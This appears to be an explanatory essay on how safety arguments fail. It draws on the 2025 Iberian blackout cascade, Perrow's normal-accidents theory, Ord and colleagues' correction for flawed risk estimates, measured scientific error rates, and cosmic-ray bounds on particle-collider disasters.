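Many Spanish power plants were absorbing reactive power that day. They also had relays that disconnect a plant if the voltage gets high enough to damage it. *The Iberian Blackout* (2025) describes the resulting feedback, in which each plant that disconnected stopped absorbing reactive power, and this raised the voltage at the relays of neighbouring plants.

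| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 and 12:19–12:22 | Power, voltage and frequency swing back and forth. Operators damp the swings by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | The main 400-kilovolt (kV) grid is below 420 kV, with no notable swings. Over the next minute, large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts (MW), and 208 MW of smaller wind and solar drops off. |
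| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with the loss of 355 MW. |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with the loss of 727 MW. |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with the loss of 928 MW. Voltage passes 435 kV. |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid. |
| 12:33:20–12:33:21 | The links to Morocco and the alternating-current lines to France disconnect. |
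| 12:33:24 | The last link to France, a direct-current line, disconnects, and the system collapses. |

The times and losses come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a set of briefing slides, and from Power Magazine and Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* (Gouverneur, 2025), a presentation of the factual report, places the point of no return after the third large loss, only 21 seconds after the first.

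### Which assumptions failed in Spain

Grid operators normally plan for the system to survive the loss of any one component, a standard called N-1. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that, by the operators' calculations, the grid met this standard all morning. A generating unit in Andalusia had become unavailable the night before. According to Gouverneur, the Spanish operator ran security assessments that morning and concluded that it didn't need a replacement for the rest of the day.

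An N-1 check simulates one loss at a time, but on the day of the blackout each loss helped cause the next. According to *The Iberian Blackout*, the standard real-time check also covers only power flows and voltages on the transmission grid, not the settings of relays inside the plants. The relay that disconnected the Granada transformer was reacting to the voltage on the side where the plants connect. The 400 kV grid on the other side was at 417.9 kV, within the normal range, so a check of the main grid alone would not have detected a problem.

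The plants also controlled voltage less well than the grid needed. Most renewable plants kept their reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, as Spanish rules then required, so when their output fell, they absorbed less, regardless of the voltage. The expert panel found that several large conventional generators met their reactive power target less than 75 percent of the time. Operators could have used shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power, but they had to switch them on by hand. They had disconnected some when the voltage dipped during the earlier swings, and at 12:32 only about 58 percent of the reactors' capacity was in use.

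The voltage limits also left almost no safety margin. Most of Europe keeps its 400 kV lines at or below 420 kV, but Spain allowed up to 435 kV and required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. At some plants, relays disconnected them below those levels, or did so instantly instead of waiting for a brief spike to pass. Digital Substation counts at least ten disconnections that broke the rules.

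As a last resort, both countries' grids could automatically disconnect customers. The system worked as intended, but its designers had built it mainly for a shortage of generation, which lowers the grid's frequency. It couldn't stop a cascade caused by high voltage, and it may have made the cascade slightly worse, because disconnecting customers reduces the load on the lines, which raises the voltage.

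Some early explanations blamed a lack of inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, denied this and reported that inertia was above the recommended level. The operator had an obvious interest in the answer, but the panel's simulations support its denial. They showed that more inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of Europe, but that a greater capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

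The panel's account may still be incomplete. Modern Power Systems noted after the factual report that investigators didn't know what had caused the two Badajoz disconnections or most of those in the third group. The final report filled some of the gaps, but WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025’* (2026) quotes passages saying that some plant owners had no fault recordings to give the panel, and that many events were too close together for anyone to establish their order. These gaps remained after a panel of 49 experts had spent about ten months investigating a system that people had designed and built.

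### Are some accidents unavoidable?

The sociologist Charles Perrow, who had studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that certain systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, by which he meant that their parts can interact in ways that the designers didn't plan and the operators can't readily see. They are also tightly coupled, so one event follows quickly from another, with little slack in which to intervene. Sooner or later, a few small failures will combine in a way that nobody foresaw and spread before anyone understands them. By "normal" he meant that such accidents are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare.

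Perrow didn't think that better safety equipment would solve the problem, because each new device can interact with everything else. He also thought that complexity calls for people on the spot who can use their own judgement, while tight coupling calls for strict central control, and he doubted that one organisation could provide both. He concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power.

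The main reply came from Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, who studied organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few serious accidents. They called these high-reliability organisations, and their examples included American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. Staff trained constantly, checked each other's work and could report their own mistakes without being punished. The carriers also offered an answer to Perrow's management problem. Crews followed the chain of command in routine work, but when something went wrong, authority passed to whoever knew most about it, whatever their rank.

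Both sides have a problem with evidence. Perrow gave no rate at which accidents should occur, so his theory fits a long safe record as well as it fits a disaster. The Berkeley group chose organisations with good records, and some of those may just have been lucky. The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two views in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons, which had never gone off by accident. He found many more close calls than the record suggested, some involving the safety measures themselves, and sided mostly with Perrow.

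The Iberian blackout looks a lot like one of Perrow's accidents. The relays that protected individual plants helped bring down the whole grid, and the operators had no time to work out what was happening. But that resemblance is weak evidence that the blackout was unavoidable. Several plants were breaking existing rules, and ENTSO-E's slides describe the remedies as already technically feasible.

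The Berkeley group's reply has a more basic limitation when actions are irreversible. Carrier crews become reliable by launching and landing aircraft thousands of times and learning from minor errors, but an agent can't learn this way if its first error is final. It can still adopt some of the crews' habits, such as rewarding people who report bad news.

### Mapping and simulating a cascade

To estimate how far a failure could spread, an engineer should start by mapping every kind of dependency, including physical connections, control signals, fuel and shared software. For each part, the map should give its normal load, the level at which it fails or disconnects, and the effect on everything else when it does. These values should be measured where possible, because plants may not behave as the rules require. Power Magazine reports that some Spanish generators seemed to be running on the manufacturer's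 default settings. Many parts that share such a setting may all disconnect at about the same time, even if no direct link connects them.

The map should also mark the parts of the system that nobody can see. Spain's grid operators could not monitor most rooftop solar panels in real time, and data from two manufacturers showed that many of the panels disconnected as the voltage rose.

The simplest simulation removes one part at a time, but checking combinations soon becomes impractical. A grid with 10,000 components has 10,000 possible single failures, about 50 million pairs and about 167 billion sets of three. Engineers can't simulate them all, so one sensible method is to start from a collapse and work backwards to the combinations that could produce it. The simulation should let each failure trigger further ones, with the protective devices included at their real settings. It should cover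 ordinary days as well as days when the system is obviously under stress, since 28 April was an ordinary, sunny spring day. It should also test each safeguard against kinds of failure it wasn't built for.

Small failures in normal operation are another source of evidence. The expert panel recommended that operators investigate every unexpected generator disconnection, because it may reveal a bad relay setting before that setting contributes to a blackout. According to Power Magazine, the panel also found the causes of the Iberian blackout remarkably similar to those of a 2024 incident in southeast Europe, so the earlier incident was a partial warning.

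A long run of harmless failures doesn't show that a network is safe. In an earlier paper, *A Simple Model of Fads and Cascading Failures*, Watts (2000) found conditions under which cascades are very rare but very large, and argued that these are hard to anticipate. With a threshold of 0.18 and an average of 5.75 neighbours, just inside the dangerous range, a single random failure has only about a 3 percent chance of starting a system-wide cascade. If the network were repaired after each failure, it would have about a 43 percent chance of surviving 30 of them. But once a cascade spreads among the vulnerable parts, the sturdier ones begin to have two or three failed neighbours each, and nearly the whole network fails.

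In the worked case, the tolerable chance of a runaway is far smaller, at one in 1.6 million. To be 95 percent confident from trials alone that the true chance is below this, the engineers would need about 4.8 million trials without a runaway. They can't safely run even one, so they have to rely on their safety argument.

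## Estimating the chance that the safety argument is wrong

The engineers in the worked case put the chance of a runaway at one in a billion, but that is the chance only if their argument is sound. They may have relied on a wrong theory, left out a pathway or made a mistake in the arithmetic, and their figure doesn't include the chance that they did. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to correct for this. Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

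P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not-A) × P(not-A)

The left-hand product is the chance that the argument is sound and the catastrophe happens anyway, through bad luck that the engineers allowed for. The right-hand product is the chance that the argument is flawed and the catastrophe happens. A safety report gives only P(X | A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The formula follows from the axioms of probability, so people can dispute only the numbers that go into it.

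### Correcting the estimate in the worked case

Ord and colleagues illustrate the formula with an estimate that is also one in a billion. They suppose that an argument that looks very solid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that even if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is only 1 in 1,000. With these values,

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.001 × 10⁻⁶

The chance of a runaway is then about one in a million, a thousand times the engineers' figure. Expected deaths rise from 8 to about 8,000. Acting would save 5,000 people, so an agent that maximizes expected lives saved should now refuse to act.

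Nearly all of the corrected risk comes from the possibility of a flaw, so a smaller number from the same argument would hardly reduce it. If the engineers had calculated one chance in 10⁴⁰, the corrected figure would still be one in a million. Physicists sometimes quote numbers this small. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano spoke in a talk at Oxford of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN near Geneva, would cause a black-hole disaster. Bethe's claim that igniting the air was "simply impossible" sets P(X | A) to zero, which also leaves the right-hand product unchanged.

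The verdict depends on both of the supposed values. For each chance of a flaw, the break-even probability sets a limit on how dangerous a flaw can be before the agent should refuse:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Highest tolerable chance of a runaway if it is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 16,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,600 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 160 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 16 |

Correcting for the chance that the safety argument is wrong matters when the stated probability is tiny and the possible loss is enormous. For most risks, it isn't worth the trouble. An extra one-in-a-million chance hardly changes a risk of 10 percent, and an extra one-in-a-million chance of a house fire is too small to worry about.

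### Errors of theory, model and calculation

Ord and colleagues divide a safety argument into theory, model and calculation to estimate how likely it is to be flawed. The theory is general background knowledge, such as Newton's mechanics. The model applies the theory to a particular case. For example, someone modelling whether an asteroid will hit the Earth has to decide which other planets to include, whether the asteroid's internal structure matters, and what values to use for the positions and masses. The calculation then produces a number from the model.

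A theory or model doesn't have to be exactly right, only adequate, meaning accurate enough for the question. Newton's mechanics is adequate for most asteroids but not for electrons in an atom. If mistakes in the arithmetic are independent of everything else, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate | theory adequate) × P(calculation correct)

Suppose the theory has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being inadequate, and the model and the calculation each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong. The chance that at least one of the three is flawed is then about 1 in 480.

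**Theory.** In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the rate at which rock conducts heat to calculate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old. It is actually about 4.5 billion years old. His estimate left out heat from radioactive decay, which nobody had discovered yet, so no reviewer at the time could have told him to include it.

On the standard account, the designers of the Castle Bravo bomb understood the relevant nuclear physics but left a reaction out of their model.

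**Calculation.** In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because Lockheed Martin's software gave results in imperial units and NASA's software treated them as metric.

A calculation error can also stay hidden for years if it appears only under extreme conditions. A bug in a search routine in the standard libraries of the programming language Java went unnoticed for nine years because it caused trouble only in very long lists. This is worrying for safety calculations because programmers test their code mostly on ordinary cases, and a catastrophe is an extreme one.

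Analysts more often distinguish between model uncertainty and parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values used in a model. Ord and colleagues find this distinction too crude because it leaves out arithmetic mistakes and flaws in the background theory.

### How often careful work turns out to be wrong

The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw was a guess, but we can compare it with some measured error rates. In 2007 Cokol, Iossifov and colleagues found that journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 papers in MEDLINE, a large database of biomedical research. They estimated that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones. Most retractions result from honest error, not misconduct. Ord and colleagues, who report these figures, treat them as a lower bound on serious flaws, because journals retract a paper only if somebody notices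 what is wrong with it.

Ord and colleagues use hospital records to estimate how often people make arithmetic errors. Across several studies, staff made some error in about 5 percent of the drug administrations they recorded, and 15 to 40 percent of those errors concerned the dose, so roughly 1 to 2 percent of doses were wrong. People who write safety reports have more time to check their work, but Ord and colleagues doubt that they are many orders of magnitude more reliable, and suggest an error rate of about 1 in 1,000 for each simple calculation. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

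Physics provides a harder test, because physicists state how uncertain their results are and others later measure the same quantities more precisely. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, examined the history of such measurements and found that physicists had consistently underestimated their errors. If the stated uncertainties had been right and the errors normally distributed, about 2 percent of new results would have fallen more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old ones. Hammitt and Shlyakhter (1999) report in *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* that the actual share was between about 10 and 40 percent.

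In *Not Normal*, Bailey (2016) did this on a much larger scale, with 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities. For each pair of measurements of the same quantity, he divided the difference by their combined stated uncertainty. If errors were normally distributed, the result should exceed 5 in about one in 1.8 million pairs.

| Type of measurement | Share of pairs more than 5 standard uncertainties apart |
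|---|---|
| Expected from a normal distribution | 0.00006% |
| Medical research | 2.0% |
| Particle physics | 2.4% |
| Nuclear physics | 3.3% |
| Fundamental physical constants | 7.8% |
| Comparisons between laboratories | 12% |

Measurements of the constants were unreliable despite the constants' importance, though much of the problem came from Newton's gravitational constant, which is notoriously hard to measure. Excluding measurements from before 2000 made little difference in most fields. Even the best national laboratories, measuring well-understood physical standards by shared methods, can expect about 0.1 percent of their results to be this far off, roughly a thousand times the rate a normal distribution predicts.

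Scientific errors often have mundane causes. A German team's measurement of the gravitational constant differed from the accepted value by 50 standard uncertainties, and it took eight years to trace the problem to a plausible but wrong assumption about one component. At the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a ring that held radioactive samples in position slipped slowly for 35 years and distorted measurements of half-lives. At CERN, electric currents leaking from a nearby railway disturbed the magnetic field of a particle accelerator.

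Measurements that agree with each other can also be wrong. Henrion and Fischhoff mention a quantity in particle physics, related to a slight asymmetry between matter and antimatter, for which the six measurements before 1973 agreed reasonably well. More accurate measurements since then have differed from the earlier average by about seven standard deviations, and nobody has explained why.

### Predicted and actual accidents

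The Space Shuttle's record is a closer comparison for judging whether an action is safe. According to a news report reposted by collectSPACE, a space history website, NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at 1 in 100,000 when the shuttles began flying, while engineers thought it was closer to 1 in 100. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 129 flights, or about 1 in 65, which is close to the engineers' estimate and about 1,500 times the managers' estimate.

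NASA later recalculated the early risks in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, using what it had learned from 30 years of flights. According to the news report, the risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which destroyed Challenger in 1986. These figures may be too pessimistic, because they imply that NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before the Challenger disaster without losing a shuttle. Still, they suggest that even the engineers were too optimistic about the early flights.

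Nuclear power has a similar history, but the evidence is weaker. In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, known as WASH-1400, estimated that a reactor's core would melt once in 20,000 years of operation. In *Severe Nuclear Accidents and Learning Effects*, Rose and Sweeting (2018) counted four core melts in power reactors worldwide in 14,766 reactor-years up to the end of 2011. They treated the three at Fukushima as one because the same earthquake and tsunami caused them. That is one melt per 3,700 reactor-years, with a 95 percent confidence interval from one in 1,442 to one in 13,548. At the predicted rate, the chance of four or more would have been less than 1 percent.

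However, WASH-1400 examined American reactors, and only one of the four accidents, at Three Mile Island, happened in the United States. Over 3,731 American reactor-years, the predicted rate implies about a 17 percent chance of at least one core melt, so that accident could have been bad luck. Later studies' estimates for different reactors ranged from about one in 250,000 to one in 2,900, which includes the observed rate. After Fukushima, critics complained that calculated accident rates were much lower than the historical ones. George Apostolakis, then one of the commissioners, thought the comparison was oversimplified, according to *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016). His objection is reasonable because a worldwide average mixes very different designs and operators, but the comparison is still good evidence against applying WASH-1400's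 figure to the world's reactors as a whole.

### How far these rates apply to a safety report

None of these error rates comes from a sample of safety arguments about global catastrophes. A typical biomedical paper gets less scrutiny than a report on whether an experiment could destroy the Earth, and the physical sciences may be less prone to error than medicine. Many flaws also don't change a paper's conclusion. These points suggest that a careful safety argument is more reliable than the average paper.

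People estimate probabilities well mostly when they make many similar forecasts and soon find out whether they were right. Hammitt and Shlyakhter give weather forecasters as the classic example. Engineers who assess the risk of a runaway chain reaction get no such practice. They also usually know which answer their employer wants. And they often work at the limits of current knowledge, where Bailey expects large errors to be more common.

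Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York, physicists asked whether it could create strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. One influential paper put the chance at less than 2 in a billion for each year of operation, but its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, more than a million times the estimated annual risk.

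The argument did have a flaw. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it appears, because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year. So an action can be safe even if experts have missed an important flaw in the safety argument for years.

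Bailey's results apply more directly to the worked case. The engineers' estimate of k was six standard errors below the threshold of 1, and they got one in a billion by assuming that errors follow a normal distribution. Bailey found that real errors fit a Student's t-distribution much better, which looks like a bell curve with heavier tails. The chance of an error larger than z standard errors falls roughly as z⁻ᵛ for large z, where v is usually between 2 and 3 and is about 10 for the best laboratories. If the engineers are as good as those laboratories, the chance that k is above 1 is about 1 in 15,000. If they are only as good as a typical team in nuclear physics, it is about 1 percent. Both are far above the break-even probability of one in 1.6 million.

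This would matter much less if k had been further from the threshold. With a calculated value of 0.5 and the same standard error of 0.005, being off by even 50 standard errors would only raise k to 0.75. Errors that are large relative to the stated uncertainty are often small in absolute terms. Robert Millikan's 1912 measurement of the electron's charge, for example, was three standard deviations off because he used a wrong value for the viscosity of air, but the error was only 0.6 percent. An agent should therefore trust a wide physical margin more than a narrow one that looks safe because the measurement was precise. But even a wide margin gives no protection if the missing ingredient is large enough.

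### A limit for the Large Hadron Collider

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the Large Hadron Collider shortly before it began operating. Critics feared that it might produce a black hole that would swallow the Earth, which then had about 6.5 billion people. The expected number of deaths is at least 6.5 billion times the right-hand product in the formula, so if society will accept at most *l* expected deaths,

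P(X | not-A) × P(not-A) ≤ l / 6,500,000,000 ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ × l

To keep expected deaths below 1,000, the chance that the safety argument contains a serious error, multiplied by the chance of disaster if it does, must be below 1.5 in 10 million. If only one in 10,000 arguments of similar quality contains a serious error, the chance of disaster given such an error must be below 0.15 percent.

Ord and colleagues thought it too bold to assume such a low value without a substantial argument, and they concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. They didn't claim that the collider was dangerous. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrative and that independent checks could considerably reduce the chance of a flaw.

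A physicist could reasonably object that 0.15 percent is far too high for a disaster that requires several speculative things to be true at once. That may well be right, but it is another argument that could be wrong, so it needs the same scrutiny as the original. The calculation also excludes future generations, and including them would make the limit stricter.

### Objections to the correction

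*Errors could make the risk smaller.* The engineers may have overestimated the chance of a runaway, and for a moderate risk that would be a good objection to adjusting their figure only upwards. But a probability of one in a billion has almost no room to fall. Correcting a flaw removes at most 8 expected deaths if the action is completely safe, but adds 8 million if the true chance is 1 in 1,000. Likewise, doubt about a calculation that catastrophe is almost certain should lower the estimate.

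One objection is that the method would forbid everything. Nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world, and if the stakes are high enough, any chance above zero might seem too high. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to cause a catastrophe, so *not* dropping it is just as likely to cause one, and the expected losses cancel out. The decision therefore depends on how much acting increases the chance of catastrophe compared with not acting.

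That answer works for pencils, but it is less satisfying for a missing ingredient, because an agent that is unaware of a danger also has no plausible account of how it would work. The agent needs other evidence to distinguish the pencil from the hydrogen bomb. Familiarity is one source, since people have dropped a great many pencils without catastrophe. A known mechanism is another. In the worked case, the engineers agree that the action starts a chain reaction and that k is close to 1, so the possible errors on the two sides clearly don't cancel.

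A related worry is Pascal's mugging, in which someone gets their way by threatening a harm so large that even a tiny chance of it outweighs everything else. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), an essay that compares warnings about AI with the warnings engineers gave before the Challenger accident, replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. The worked case is less clear because its corrected probability, one in a million, is small, though people regularly take precautions against smaller risks to a single life.

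The most serious objection is that P(X | not-A), the chance of a runaway if the argument is flawed, is guesswork. If that chance and the chance of a flaw could each be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100, expected deaths in the worked case range from about 90 to about 800,000. Acting would save 5,000 lives, which falls inside that range, so we can't decide whether to act from the formula alone.

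Still, an agent that takes the safety report at face value is also guessing, because it assumes that the chance of a flaw is zero. The record of retractions, mismeasured constants and shuttle failures makes that assumption hard to defend. *Big Bang, Low Bar* argues that risk managers often use imprecise, contested probabilities based on expert judgement, and that there is no alternative to using them when doing nothing is one of the options. The Challenger engineers also had no large statistical trials to rely on.

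An agent can make the guess less arbitrary by breaking it into parts. In the worked case, it might estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the engineers missed a pathway and a 1 in 10 chance that such a pathway would add 0.05 or more to k. That would raise k to at least 1.02, which gives a single starting event a 3.9 percent chance of running away. Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 3.9 in a million chance of a runaway, or about 31,000 expected deaths. These estimates are still rough, but other engineers can criticise each one separately, and a better search for pathways would lower the chance that one was missed.

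Both unknown terms must also use the same definition of "flawed". Flaws are common but mostly harmless if the definition includes every misprint, and rarer but more dangerous if it includes only errors that overturn the conclusion. Combining the frequency of misprints with the danger of a missed pathway would greatly exaggerate the risk.

*The correction could itself be wrong.* Ord and colleagues accept this, but argue that it makes less difference than one might expect. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that their argument fails and that one should take safety reports at face value. The overall estimate is then

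0.9 × 10⁻⁹ + 0.1 × 10⁻⁶ ≈ 10⁻⁷

which is still a hundred times the original. In the worked case, however, this is enough to reverse the decision again, because expected deaths fall to about 800. The agent would need to be at least 62 percent confident in the correction for refusing to come out ahead. The 90 percent seems far too generous to the safety report, though. The formula is a theorem, so what can be wrong is the values put into it, and the true values may be higher as well as lower.

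### Making a flaw less likely

Pessimistic inputs, like those in the 1946 calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere, give little protection against a wrong theory or an arithmetic error. An agent needs other checks to catch those.

**Independent arguments.** Suppose the engineers find another argument for safety that also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If the two arguments fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of a runaway when both are flawed is still 1 in 1,000, expected deaths drop from about 8,000 to about 16. The arguments are unlikely to be fully independent, since the same people may have written both using the same theory. But even if the new argument fails in one of every ten cases where the original does, expected deaths drop to about 800.

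The agent may count the new argument twice. It may have judged that a flaw in the original argument would probably be harmless because it already had the new one in mind. If both fail, it has lost that reassurance, and the chance of a runaway could be higher than 1 in 1,000. If that chance is 1 percent and the overlap is still one in ten, expected deaths return to about 8,000.

A 2008 safety analysis of the Large Hadron Collider by Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave several arguments that black holes made by the collider wouldn't endanger the Earth. They first argued that, under a range of theories, any such black hole would quickly evaporate. They then argued that one that couldn't evaporate probably couldn't lose its electric charge either, and would interact with matter in such a way that the evidence from natural cosmic rays would apply. Finally, they calculated how fast a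 stable, neutral black hole would grow. They found that either it would take longer than the Earth's natural lifetime to consume the planet, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each argument covers some of the cases in which the previous one fails.

Ord and colleagues consider replication the most effective way to remove many errors. How much it achieves depends on what the new team changes. Repeating the arithmetic will catch a confusion of units, but a team that reuses the original model will repeat its omissions. To find those, it should build its own model from the theory, preferably without knowing the first team's answer. Bailey found that physics measurements published close together in time agree better than those published far apart, which suggests that scientists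 either share methods or are influenced by the results they expect.

In Bailey's rough model, scientists usually notice large errors by comparing results obtained under different conditions, and each truly independent comparison increases the exponent v by about 1. Raising v from 2 to 3 cuts the chance of an error more than ten times the stated uncertainty from about 1 percent to about 0.2 percent. The low exponents Bailey found in real data imply that most results have had very few independent checks, however many times scientists repeated the measurement.

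Two opposing teams of experts can examine the risk. One tries to assess it objectively, the other tries to show that the action is dangerous, and they criticise each other's work over several rounds. This should reduce the unconscious bias towards a convenient answer, and it gives the critics a reason to look for pathways to catastrophe that the first team would rather not find. The critics need enough time, money and access to data to do this properly.

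**Tests on smaller events.** A theory that predicts the rate of catastrophes may also predict the rate of lesser failures, which happen often enough to count. Feynman (1986), a physicist on the commission that investigated the Challenger accident, noted that no reasonable number of flights could confirm a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. But if the true rate was much higher, flights would soon produce problems and near failures. NASA had known for years about the weakness in the booster seals that destroyed Challenger.

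Rose and Sweeting found that core melts were too rare to show whether reactor operators were learning from experience, so they also counted less serious incidents. The rate of these incidents fell from about 1 in 100 reactor-years in 1963 to 1 in 250 in 2010. Such evidence is useful only if small and large failures have related causes. Eliminating every minor leak at Fukushima, for example, would not have stopped the tsunami from coming over its sea wall.

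## Testing the argument against what nature has already done

The engineers in the worked case can't run millions of trials of a process that might kill everyone, but the same process may already have happened many times in nature. If it has, and no runaway followed, that record limits how dangerous the action can be even if their theory is incomplete, because anything they left out of their model would still have been present in the natural events.

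Suppose an event has happened N times without a runaway, and each event had the same independent chance of starting one. With 95 percent confidence, that chance is at most about 3 / N. Someone who plans n more events therefore faces a total risk of at most about

3 × n / N

Physicists have developed this kind of argument furthest for particle colliders, because cosmic rays (fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei) have been colliding with matter for billions of years.

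### Three ways a collider might destroy the Earth

**Vacuum decay.** Physicists think empty space has a structure and might exist in more than one state, as water can be liquid or solid. If its present state isn't the one with the lowest energy, a violent collision might create a small bubble of a lower-energy state. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

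**Strangelets.** Ordinary nuclei consist of two types of quark, called up and down. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter that also contained many strange quarks. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, lists four conditions for a disaster at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, strangelets would have to last long enough to do harm, a collision would have to be capable of producing one, and it would have to be negatively charged. A positive strangelet would repel nuclei, but a negative one would attract and absorb them, and might eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

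**Black holes.** Jaffe and colleagues estimated that gravity in a RHIC collision would be about 10²² times too weak to form a black hole. In 1999 physicists assured the public that no collider would reach the necessary energy in the foreseeable future. But according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, two teams of theorists showed in 2001 that the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), then under construction, might produce black holes. This could happen if space has extra dimensions that make gravity much stronger at very short distances. In 2003 a group at CERN offered a different reassurance, that any such black hole would rapidly evaporate.

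### The cosmic-ray argument

In 1983 the astrophysicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees asked whether an experiment could trigger vacuum decay. They rejected the idea because cosmic rays must already have produced far more violent collisions than any collider could. *A Resource Letter on Physical Eschatology*, a bibliography on the far future of the universe, lists their paper as the first to raise the possibility.

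Jaffe and colleagues updated the calculation for RHIC. They estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at RHIC's energy or above, had happened near enough and long enough ago for a bubble to have reached the Earth. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Dividing the second number by the first gives a risk below 2 in 10³⁶. But RHIC collides gold nuclei, and nuclei that heavy are much rarer in cosmic rays. Counting only collisions between nuclei that heavy raises the limit to 2 in 10²⁶.

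*Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) makes a similar count for protons at the LHC. Two LHC protons meet head-on, but a cosmic ray usually hits a particle that is almost stationary, and most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. The cosmic ray therefore needs about 14,000 times the energy of a single LHC proton to match an LHC collision. Even so, more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays with at least that energy have struck the Earth. The table gives the paper's totals in "LHC programmes", where one programme is all the collisions planned for the collider's lifetime. The limits follow from the 3 / N rule, and the expected deaths assume 8 billion people.

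| Where the cosmic rays struck | LHC programmes so far | Highest risk per programme | Expected deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 240,000 |
| Sun | 1 billion | 3 in a billion | 24 |
| Stars in the visible universe | 10³¹ | 3 in 10³¹ | practically none |

The Earth's record is surprisingly weak evidence, because it supplies only 100,000 of the 4.8 million clean trials the worked case would need. The stars provide more than enough trials, but only if a collision between a cosmic ray and a star is equivalent to one in a collider.

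### Fast strangelets and slow ones

When a cosmic ray hits a stationary nucleus, anything it creates flies forward at close to the speed of light. In a collider, the momentum of the two beams cancels, so a new particle may be almost at rest. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, saw that this difference could undermine the usual argument that colliders are safe because the Moon has survived billions of years of cosmic rays. A fast strangelet would almost certainly break up when it hit other nuclei, but one moving at less than about a tenth of the speed of light would have a fair chance of surviving, coming to rest and absorbing matter. The Moon may have survived because cosmic rays produced only fast strangelets.

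Dar and colleagues therefore looked for natural collisions that were also head-on. Two cosmic rays occasionally meet in space with nearly equal energies and opposite directions, and anything they create moves slowly. If p is the chance that one collision at RHIC's energy produces a slow, dangerous strangelet, the calculation runs roughly like this:

1. The measured amounts of iron and heavier nuclei in cosmic rays give the rate at which two lead nuclei, which are similar to gold, meet in this way.
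2. Over 10 billion years, the strangelets from these collisions would build up to about 10⁻⁴¹ × p in each cubic centimetre of interstellar gas.
3. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas, so it would contain about 10¹⁶ × p strangelets.
4. A strangelet would consume its star in an explosion resembling a supernova. A typical galaxy has no more than about five supernovae in a thousand years, and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets added half as many again. This requires p to be below 10⁻¹⁹.
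5. RHIC would produce 20 billion collisions a year, so the risk is below 2 in a billion per year.

The calculation relies on assumptions about cosmic rays, magnetic fields, star formation and exploding stars instead of a theory of how strangelets form. This is why the argument needs about 30 steps and is so exposed to error. Ord and colleagues add that different versions of the paper contained mistakes in the probabilities, though these may have been only typesetting errors.

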